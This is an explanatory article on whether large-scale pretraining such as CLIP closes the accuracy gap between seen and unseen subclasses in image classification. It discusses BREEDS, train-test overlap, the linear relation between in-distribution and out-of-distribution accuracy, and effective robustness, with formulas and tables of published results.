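# Does large-scale pretraining close the accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses?

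## Seen and unseen subclasses under one label

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and the labels are usually broad. The label "dog" is a superclass, and each breed it covers, such as poodle, terrier or dalmatian, is a subclass. The training pictures will not include every breed. A classifier that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers tends to mislabel dalmatians more often than new pictures of poodles.

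The subclass gap is accuracy on seen subclasses minus accuracy on unseen subclasses of the same superclasses, in percentage points. A classifier with 92% accuracy on seen subclasses and 58% on unseen ones has a gap of 34 points. The test pictures of both seen and unseen subclasses are new to the classifier, so the gap does not come from memorised photographs. The classifier only has to name the superclass, so "dog" is a fully correct answer for a dalmatian.

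Since about 2021, the obvious way to try to close the gap has been to start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. This might help for two different reasons. Pretraining at that scale might produce models that extend a label to subclasses absent from their training data, or it might simply leave very few subclasses absent.

### Absent is different from rare

In subpopulation shift, the subgroups of a class, or their frequencies, differ between training and test data. The term covers problems that behave differently, which *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts into four basic types. In class imbalance, some labels have far fewer examples than others. In spurious correlation, an incidental feature such as the background is correlated with the label during training. In attribute imbalance, a subgroup is scarce in the training data, and in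 attribute generalization it is missing.

Their formalism makes the last distinction precise. They treat a picture $x$ as the product of core features $x_{core}$, which define the label $y$, and attributes $a$, which can vary without changing the label. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y).$$

Take $a$ to be the breed. If one training dog in a hundred is a dalmatian, the middle factor has a value, though the model estimates it from few examples and will probably be less confident of "dog" when the picture shows a dalmatian. If the training data contain no dalmatians, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the data fix no value at all. Whatever the model then does with a dalmatian depends on how well it picked up the core features. (The clean separation is an idealisation. It is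 hard to say where a dalmatian's dogness stops and its dalmatianness begins.)

Many remedies for rare subclasses therefore don't work for absent ones. An engineer can show the model its few dalmatians more often, or give them more weight in the loss, but only if the training data contains some. Below, "unseen subclass" means an absent one.

### How BREEDS builds the test

The standard test for absent subclasses comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), as does the example of poodles, terriers and dalmatians. *BREEDS* reuses pictures from ImageNet, a dataset long used to train vision models, which sorts them into a thousand narrow classes, many of them dog breeds. It merges related classes under one broad label and keeps the original class names as subclass annotations, so the subclasses need no new pictures or labeling.

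ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. WordNet is a poor guide to what things look like. It groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", for example. Its branch for "dog" is 25 times larger than its branch for "cat", and a single entry can have several parents, so superclasses overlap. To merge the classes, Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand, deleting abstract groupings, moving categories of similar specificity to the same depth, and leaving each entry with one parent.

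The remaining steps are automatic. Choosing a depth in the tree fixes the superclasses. The procedure then draws the same number of subclasses at random for each superclass and splits them at random into two equal halves, a source half for training and a target half used only at test time. In the task called Living-17, the source dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. (The dalmatian is only an illustration in the introduction.) Because both halves come from the same dataset, differences in cameras, websites or labelling practice cannot account for much of the gap. Because the split is random, the unseen half should be no harder on average than the seen half.

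A gap would mean little if the superclasses were arbitrary, so crowd workers tried the tasks too. They saw two groups of source pictures, 20 per group, without being told what the groups were, and then sorted new pictures into one group or the other. They did slightly worse on target subclasses than on source subclasses, and for two of the four tasks the difference fell within the confidence interval. This shows that the groupings make visual sense. Comparing the models with these workers is a little unfair, though, because the workers had seen animals all their lives and could recognise a dog without being given the word "dog", which made them more like a pretrained model than like the models of 2020.

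### The results of 2020

Those models, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, were trained only on the source pictures. In most cases, their accuracy fell by more than 30 points between source and target. The figures below are for ResNet-50, a common image network of the period, with the gap calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Subclass gap | Accuracy, unseen, after retraining the last layer |
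|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% |

ResNet-50 did generalize to some extent. It scored 58% on kinds of animals it had no examples of, about ten times the 6% expected from guessing among 17 superclasses. But it still got about two in five of those pictures wrong, compared with about one in thirteen for familiar kinds.

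The gap also depends on which subclasses are assigned to the source and target. When Santurkar and colleagues chose target subclasses further from the source subclasses in the hierarchy, target accuracy fell considerably while source accuracy stayed the same. When they chose closer subclasses, target accuracy rose. A gap of 34 points is therefore specific to a particular split, and comparing gaps across tasks with different splits and numbers of classes is risky. Within a task, networks with higher source accuracy also kept a larger share of it on the target. Common methods for making networks more robust, such as training on deliberately perturbed images or blanking out random patches, improved the ratio of target to source accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

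An image network of this type turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each label. For the last column of the table, Santurkar and colleagues froze everything below that layer and retrained the layer on labelled target pictures. This recovered between 58% and 81% of ResNet-50's gap, depending on the task (percentages calculated from the table). Features learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese evidently separate papillons from wolves and foxes fairly well, and much of the original error came from the final layer.

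This test helps explain the gap but doesn't offer a way to close it, because the retraining uses labelled pictures of the subclasses that were meant to be unseen. It also slightly overstates the retrained networks' accuracy, since the experimenters picked the learning rate by test accuracy. Even so, the retrained networks were less accurate than networks trained from start to finish on the target pictures, so the features themselves were missing something too.

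All of this predates CLIP, and it is the baseline against which to judge pretraining.

### Pretraining, and how CLIP labels a picture

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before applying it to a particular task. Fine-tuning then continues to train all of the model's weights on the task's labelled data. Linear probing keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new final linear layer. This is the same as the last-layer retraining above, but it uses the task's own training data. A third approach, which the CLIP model popularized, uses no task data.

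Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. No one assigned labels. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder $g$ that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder $h$ that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training goes as follows:

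1. Draw a batch of $N$ picture-text pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768.
2. Encode every picture $x_i$ and every text $s_j$, scale all the vectors to length one, and compute the similarity of each picture to each text. With a learned scaling constant $\tau$, this gives an $N \times N$ table of scores $S_{ij} = \langle g(x_i), h(s_j)\rangle / \tau$.
3. Adjust both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2-N$ false pairs score low.

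The quantity that training minimises is the average of two ordinary classification losses, one for picking the right text for each picture and one for picking the right picture for each text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}}\right].$$

The word for this is contrastive training, because each true pair competes with the false ones in its batch.

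Zero-shot classification uses the same encoders. Each label gets a short caption, such as "A photo of a dog." or "A photo of a cat.", and the model chooses the label whose encoded caption is most similar to the encoded picture. In the notation of *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), the prediction is $\arg\max_j \langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$, where $s_j$ is now the caption for label $j$. The caption vectors serve as a final linear layer, which zero-shot CLIP builds from the class names instead of learning it from labelled examples, as a linear probe would.

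The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

The 2020 networks were trained on a single dataset, so a subclass was either in the training data or not. A pretrained model learns from both pretraining data and fine-tuning data, and a subclass such as dalmatians can be missing from either.

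Suppose first that the unseen subclasses are missing only from the task labels. The pretraining data contain plenty of captioned images of dalmatians, and the model is then fine-tuned on poodles and terriers under the label "dog". If it still labels dalmatians correctly, then pretraining had already placed them near other dogs in the model's representation, and fine-tuning did not undo it. This tests whether the model retains and uses what it learned in pretraining.

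Suppose dalmatians are missing from the pretraining data, but the task's training data includes labelled ones. A manufacturer would ordinarily be in this situation with, for example, a new machine part that has never appeared on the web. High accuracy on dalmatians would show that the pretrained features are general enough to describe something new once the model has labelled examples.

Finally, suppose that dalmatians are missing from both the pretraining data and the labels. The model then has to extend "dog" to a kind of dog it has never seen. Only this case repeats the 2020 BREEDS test. A high score when dalmatians are missing only from the labels is weak evidence about this case, because a model that can't extend a label to new kinds could still do well if it had learned about dalmatians from their captions.

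CLIP probably saw the BREEDS target subclasses during pretraining. To assemble its 400 million image-text pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every WordNet entry. BREEDS's subclasses are ImageNet classes, which are themselves WordNet entries, so the researchers had in effect searched for papillons and Great Pyrenees by name. A search does not guarantee good pictures, and companies seldom disclose enough about such data for outsiders to count them. Still, it would be odd to call these subclasses unseen without specifying the model or dataset. This caution applies even more to networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose training set contains labeled images of BREEDS's target subclasses.

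Part of the confusion comes from the term "zero-shot", which used to mean recognising categories that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues said they were using it more broadly, for performance on datasets the model had not trained on. A test can be zero-shot in this broader sense even if the training data included every category in the test dataset.

Subclasses "seen" in pretraining also vary in how often they appear, and some may have very few pictures. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) counted how often ImageNet classes appear in LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with captions. T-shirts and mobile phones are very common. Among the rarest are biological kinds such as the barn spider, which is one of the BREEDS subclasses.

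Zero-shot learning had the same problem before CLIP's release in 2021. Researchers commonly took their image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and then tested on supposedly unseen animals and objects. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) checked the test classes against ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In one popular benchmark, 7 of the 12 "unseen" classes were in ImageNet, and in another, 6 of 10 were, including the leopard and the giant panda. Every method scored higher on the overlapping classes. New splits removed the overlap, and *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) notes that accuracy then fell significantly for all methods. These splits are close to the case of the dalmatian missing from both datasets, except that the model has to recognise a new class from a description, whereas a BREEDS model has to assign a new subclass to a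 class it already has.

### Does it matter what was in the pretraining data?

In a training set of 400 million, a few individual pictures that match or closely resemble test pictures mostly explain little of a model's accuracy. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for test pictures that were also in CLIP's training data, and estimated that the overlap raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) pruned the training pictures that most resembled the test sets, and the retrained models lost little accuracy. However, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that an open version of CLIP was about 14 points more accurate on ImageNet test pictures with near-copies in its training data than on the rest. These findings are compatible if such pictures are few. Widely copied pictures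 may also be easier to begin with, in which case some of the 14-point gap is not due to leakage.

But a training set stripped of near-copies of the test pictures can still contain many other pictures of the same kind of thing. With every near-copy of a test dalmatian removed, there may be thousands of other dalmatians left. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made this point about visual styles in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They estimated that the pruned training set from the earlier experiment still held some 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. So they filtered renditions out of a set of web pictures as strictly as they could, leaving 57 million pictures, and trained CLIP on these from scratch. On cleaned tests of renditions, it scored 17.8%, against 39.6% for a CLIP model trained on the same number of unfiltered pictures. On ordinary photographs,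 the filtered model was slightly better, 39.7% to 37.0%, so the filtering had not simply made the model worse in general.

This result concerns styles and may not hold for subclasses. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one in almost every pixel, while a dalmatian shares legs, ears, fur and posture with a terrier. One could therefore reasonably expect leaving a breed out of the training data to reduce accuracy less than leaving out a style. The experiment does show that a high score on supposedly unfamiliar data can fall by more than half when the data really are unfamiliar.

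Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran an easier version that is closer to the subclass case. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every class, pictures of every class in several other styles, and sketches of only some classes. They then tested the models on sketches of the remaining classes. Accuracy was 28.1%, against 44.3% for a model that had also trained on sketches of those classes. For clip art, the figures were 27.6% and 36.6%. The model had seen both the class and the style, but not together. It would have less relevant training data for a dalmatian missing from both datasets.

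Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, reported an even plainer case with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% right, and a very simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. When they searched the pretraining data, they found almost nothing that looked like MNIST. An accuracy of 88% is far above chance for ten digits, so a good deal did carry over from other material. Still, they concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on training on so much data that nothing is unfamiliar, which they called "a naive assumption".

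Testing the strict case directly requires removing a subclass from the pretraining data and pretraining again, which takes a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) avoids this with an unlearning procedure that makes an already trained CLIP model perform as if certain visual domains had not been in its data. It is unclear how closely such a model resembles one that never learned those domains, and features that they helped to shape may well remain after unlearning.

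## How accuracy on seen data predicts accuracy on shifted data

Suppose a pretrained model has a subclass gap of 10 points on a task where ResNet-50 had a gap of 34. The pretrained model is probably also more accurate on the seen subclasses, and models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data. To tell whether pretraining helps beyond this, we need to compare the model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with the accuracy expected of a model with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy. For subclasses, ID means new pictures of seen subclasses and OOD means pictures of unseen ones. Most of the evidence below comes from other shifts, such as new cameras or later years, but the comparison works the same way.

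### The scatter plot

Classical theory gives only a loose answer. For a model $f$, a training distribution $D$ and a shifted distribution $D'$, it guarantees that

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions. When the distance is large, the bound permits almost any OOD accuracy, and two models with the same ID accuracy could end up far apart.

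Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on the same data, varying nearly everything else, and tested each one on an ID test set and an OOD test set. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern image networks. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line usually ran below the diagonal, meaning that OOD accuracy was lower than ID accuracy.

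The line is at its straightest after a rescaling of both axes by the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This function turns an accuracy $p$ into the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale therefore stretches out near 100%, where gaining a single point means removing a large share of the remaining errors. With a slope $s$ and an offset $b$, the trend is

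$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{OOD})=s\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID})+b.$$

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. These are some of the values that Miller and colleagues reported:

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
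| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten broad classes such as "dog" and "truck". For the re-collected test sets, researchers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but a standard ResNet still loses 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collection of CIFAR-10. Despite such drops, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on the re-collected one very well. The wildlife photo scores are macro F1, an average over species that gives rare animals as much weight as common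 ones.

The satellite row is the closest to a subclass problem. The task is to name the use of land or buildings, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge", and the OOD score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions. The worst region was generally Africa, which had the second fewest training images. Overall ID accuracy still predicted the worst region's accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.984. However, the training data did include some African images, though they were scarce.

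*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) lists BREEDS, which tests models on subclasses absent from training, among the benchmarks where earlier researchers had found the linear pattern. The BREEDS results of Santurkar and colleagues also suggest this pattern.

### What moves a model along the line

Some ordinary ways of improving a model don't change the line that relates accuracy on seen data to accuracy on shifted data. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. They also tested a ResNet after each of 350 passes through the data, and varied network depth, learning rate and regularisation. The resulting models had very different accuracies, but they all lay on the same line as the main set of models, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. A ridge regression on raw pixels lay on the same line as a good ResNet,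 but lower down.

The satellite images gave the same result. Changes in model size, training time and training set size moved models along the line, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.91 even for the worst region.

If subclasses behave the same way, a classifier trained on twice as many poodles and terriers should get better at recognizing dalmatians, but only by as much as its improvement on poodles and terriers predicts. More data of the same kind can narrow the subclass gap this way without giving the model any special ability to handle new breeds.

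### A simple theory of the line

It is not obvious why such different models should share one line. Miller and colleagues offer a candidate explanation based on a toy problem with two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=1$. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and each class is a round cloud of points:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The vector $\mu$ sets where the two clouds are centred, and $\sigma$ sets how spread out they are. The shift changes both:

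$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount of the original difference between the classes that remains, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the noise grows, and $\beta$ is how far the centres move in a new direction $\Delta$, chosen at random from all directions.

A linear classifier gives each input the label $\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x)$. Its ID accuracy works out to $\Phi\!\left(\theta^\top\mu/(\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma)\right)$, so the probit of its accuracy is simply a ratio of signal to noise. The same calculation on the shifted data gives

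$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term depends on how well the classifier happens to line up with the new direction. If the classifier knows nothing about $\Delta$, the two are almost at right angles, because in a space with many dimensions nearly all directions are at right angles to any given one. Theorem 1 makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

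$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For $d=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is below 0.009. Good and bad classifiers therefore all end up close to the same line.

The theorem requires $\theta$ to be independent of $\Delta$. A classifier trained only on $D$ meets this condition, but a pretrained one may not, because its pretraining data could contain information about the shift. $\theta$ can then point partly in the direction of $\Delta$, which makes the second term positive and puts the model above the line. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution related to the shifted one, which raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy.

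If we apply the idea loosely to dog breeds, $\Delta$ is whatever distinguishes dalmatians from poodles and terriers. A model pretrained on captioned images of dalmatians has information about $\Delta$, while a model that has never seen a dalmatian has at most what it learned from other spotted animals. A model's position above the line would then suggest that its pretraining data contained useful information about $\Delta$.

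The theorem covers only linear classifiers on data that form two round clouds, which real pictures don't. It still predicts one of the exceptions. If the noise in the shifted data has a different shape from the variation in the original data, the linear relationship between the two accuracies should break down. For CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary Gaussian noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44, and it rose to 0.93 when the experimenters reshaped the noise to have the same covariance as the pictures.

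### Effective robustness

Once there is a line for ordinary models, one can ask how far above it a new model sits. Taori and colleagues introduced this quantity in 2020 under the name effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, give the formula as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b.$$

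In this formula, $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy expected of a baseline model with ID accuracy $x$, and $w$ and $b$ come from a linear regression on the baseline models. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem. The logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, has much the same effect as the probit. A model with $\rho=0$ has exactly the OOD accuracy expected of a baseline model with the same ID accuracy.

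The subclass gap therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{gap}(f)=\big[\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f))\big]-\rho(f).$$

The term in brackets is the gap that an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would have. A model can reduce its gap by changing either part.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. In one of their simulations Miller and colleagues set $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, which gives a slope of 0.7. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the probit is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, and converting back gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 87.5%. The same steps for other models on the line give these values:

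| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD error rate divided by ID error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

Every model in the table has zero effective robustness. Going from 95% to 99% ID accuracy cuts the gap from 7.5 to about 4.2 points, as the line predicts. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a model has become more robust. The gap can also widen as a model improves, as it does between 80% and 90%. The ratio of errors on shifted data to errors on familiar data (last column) rises steadily with accuracy, reaching fifteen at 99.9%, even though the gap there is tiny.

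A model with 95% ID accuracy and 91% OOD accuracy would have a gap of 4 points. This is nearly the same as the 99% model's gap in the table, but its effective robustness would be 3.5 points. Reporting only the gaps would make the two models look equally robust.

(The slope of 0.7 is only an illustration, and real subclass shifts can be much harsher. With no offset, this line would predict about 84% on unseen subclasses for ResNet-50 on Living-17, given its 92.4% on seen ones. Its actual accuracy was 58.2%.)

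The distinction still matters for newer image models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under nuisances of gradually varying strength. Larger models lost less accuracy there, but this advantage disappeared once the experimenters controlled for ID accuracy. The larger models did better under the shift because they were more accurate to begin with, and having more parameters gave no further benefit.

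Researchers now make the same kind of correction for language models. Models with better ID accuracy also tend to have better OOD accuracy, so two OOD test sets will usually rank models similarly. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this similarity as trivial, so it regresses out ID accuracy before testing whether gains on one OOD test set go with gains on another. In tabular data, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) uses the $R^2$ of the fit to judge whether there is a linear trend at all, and plots F1 scores as well as accuracies because shifts often coincide with class imbalance. None of this work concerns unseen subclasses, but it suggests that the correction is still useful for models newer than those of 2021.

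One weakness of effective robustness is that making a model worse can increase it, as Miller and colleagues point out. If a two-class model on the line above has 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy, replacing half of its answers with coin flips lowers those accuracies to 72.5% and about 68.8%. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy at 72.5% ID accuracy, so the damaged model now has about 2.5 points of effective robustness. Effective robustness therefore means little unless OOD accuracy is reported alongside it.

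This relationship also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution (ID). Shi and colleagues show that the choice can reverse a comparison between models trained on different data.

### What pretraining did to the line

The term "in-distribution" is ambiguous for a pretrained model because it could also cover the pretraining data. Miller and colleagues used it only for the task's own training data. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on each task and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

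On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks had higher accuracy on both the ID and OOD test sets, but they lay on the same line as the other networks. Pretraining helped in the same way as a better architecture or more CIFAR-10 images would, and it added no effective robustness.

On the wildlife photos, however, fine-tuned networks followed a separate line from the other models. The task is to name the animal, if there is one, in pictures from automatic cameras, and the OOD pictures come from cameras that contributed nothing to the training set. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet covers many more viewpoints than the training cameras do, and that this helps with a camera in a new position. It would help little with satellite pictures, which are always taken from directly overhead. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate viewpoint from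 everything else that ImageNet contains. The wildlife measurements are also noisy, since many species have ten or fewer test pictures.

On the wildlife data, networks fine-tuned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also seemed to lie above the line for networks fine-tuned without it. But the networks that scored best on both test sets had used no weight decay.

CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet in finer form. For example, ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds where CIFAR-10 has one label, "dog". ImageNet networks were therefore tested on CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning, counting any breed as "dog". These networks lay above the ordinary line, closer to the diagonal, so part of the usual drop on CIFAR-10.2 seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself, which biases a model towards patterns peculiar to that dataset. But even these networks stayed below the diagonal,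 so the new pictures are probably also harder for current methods. The fine-tuned networks were back on the ordinary line, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the advantage.

The two CLIP models in the study show how much the task matters. With a linear probe, they lay above the line on CIFAR-10 and close to it on the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's web pictures include far more cats and trucks than aerial views of shopping malls. (On ImageNet's shifted test sets, zero-shot CLIP lay well above the line, although the right baseline for that comparison is in dispute.)

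The source of extra data seems to matter more than simply having it. One CIFAR-10 model had trained on additional pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 came. It lay exactly on the line, although one might have expected the extra data to put it above. The extra pictures had been selected with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which may have filtered out any added variety in the larger collection.

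### Where the points scatter

On some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy have only a weak linear relationship. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD patches from another, with different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.40.

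Averaging each model over ten training runs did not make ID accuracy a better predictor of OOD accuracy, and among networks pretrained on ImageNet the $R^2$ was even lower, at 0.05. Using knowledge of the specific shift did help. When Miller and colleagues varied the colours of the training patches to imitate differences in staining, average OOD accuracy rose considerably and the $R^2$ reached 0.77. With averaging over runs it reached 0.95, although by then all the models had high ID accuracy, so the relationship was tested over a narrower range.

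The test set may be part of the problem, because the OOD patches come from only ten slides and patches from the same slide resemble each other. To see whether this could matter, the experimenters built test sets from varying numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures, each repeated many times with small alterations. The linear fit was poor with very few distinct pictures and good with hundreds. A test of unseen subclasses can have the same problem if it has thousands of pictures but only two or three unseen subclasses, because luck with a single subclass can then change the overall result.

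A faulty ID test can also disrupt the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In an earlier version of the wildlife data, some ID test photos came from the same burst of shots as training photos. Fine-tuned networks all scored well on that test, but their OOD scores varied widely, so high accuracy on near-copies of the training data did little to predict accuracy on photos from new cameras.

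### Where the line bends

Liang and colleagues studied subpopulation shift directly. They trained 500 models on data in which, typically, 90% of the pictures came from a majority subpopulation and 10% from a minority, and tested them on an even mixture of the two. Some of their datasets also had a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

In a plot of majority accuracy against minority accuracy, the points fell on a curve, described in the paper as a "moon shape". Probit rescaling straightened the curve when the subpopulations were merely rare, but not when there was a spurious correlation. The curve appeared both in networks pretrained on ImageNet and in networks trained from scratch, so pretraining of that kind did not remove it.

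To test whether the spurious correlation caused the curve, researchers trained models to tell pictures of things in the air (birds and planes) from pictures of things on land (horses and cars). They varied how strongly the air or land label correlated with being an animal or a vehicle, while keeping the size of every class and subpopulation fixed. The points curved more as the correlation got stronger.

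Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority, but ID accuracy does not show this. If one model is 2 points better than another on the majority and 5 points worse on the minority, it is 1.3 points better on the 90–10 mixture but 1.5 points worse on the even mixture.

For subclasses, the straight line is therefore a reasonable baseline when no misleading cue differs between the seen and unseen ones, as in a random split of breeds. If, for example, all the training dogs were photographed on grass and the unseen breed appears mostly indoors, the line will tend to overestimate accuracy on the unseen breed.

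### Where the line reverses

A stronger objection is that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises. If a picture's background goes with one class in training and another in the test, relying more on the background makes a model more accurate on ID data and less accurate on OOD data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding one such feature can lower the error on ID data and raise it on OOD data. They also looked for the effect in practice.

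On Camelyon17, one study froze pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer a thousand times, varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data. For most of the pretrained networks, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had slightly lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so the study also trained sets of 24 classifiers at once, with a penalty that pushed each one to use different features. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed the downward trend clearly, along with a rising trend among the weaker models. Tests on five further datasets, without the penalty, found inverse patterns to some extent in four.

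The way models are selected and plotted can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models, stopped them all after the same number of training passes, and put all the pretrained networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band with no visible downward trends. An earlier large study had reported the same pattern and no trade-off. Researchers also commonly choose which version of a model to report by its ID accuracy, which discards the versions that would show a trade-off. A published subclass gap may therefore come from a model that was not the best available on unseen subclasses.

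Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how common the reversal is. Their clearest examples came from classifiers they had deliberately pushed towards unusual features. They expect reversals mainly under large shifts, where more of the features that worked in training become misleading.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, point to memorised wrong labels as another cause. They fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks on a version of the satellite data in which the region was correlated with the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With a label noise probability of 0.5 and training continued until the networks fitted every training label, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. When training stopped before the networks fitted every label, the relation was positive again, though weaker than with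 clean labels.

Their explanation uses the same kind of linear model as the theory of the line, but with a different assumption about the shift. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier must put weight on nuisance features, which are unrelated to the true class. Each weight is small and does little harm on familiar data, but if the shift moves many of those features against the classifier's weights, the harm adds up. They prove that the classifier then gets a given input wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of nuisance features in use. In Miller and colleagues' theory, the shift points in a random direction, so these effects nearly cancel.

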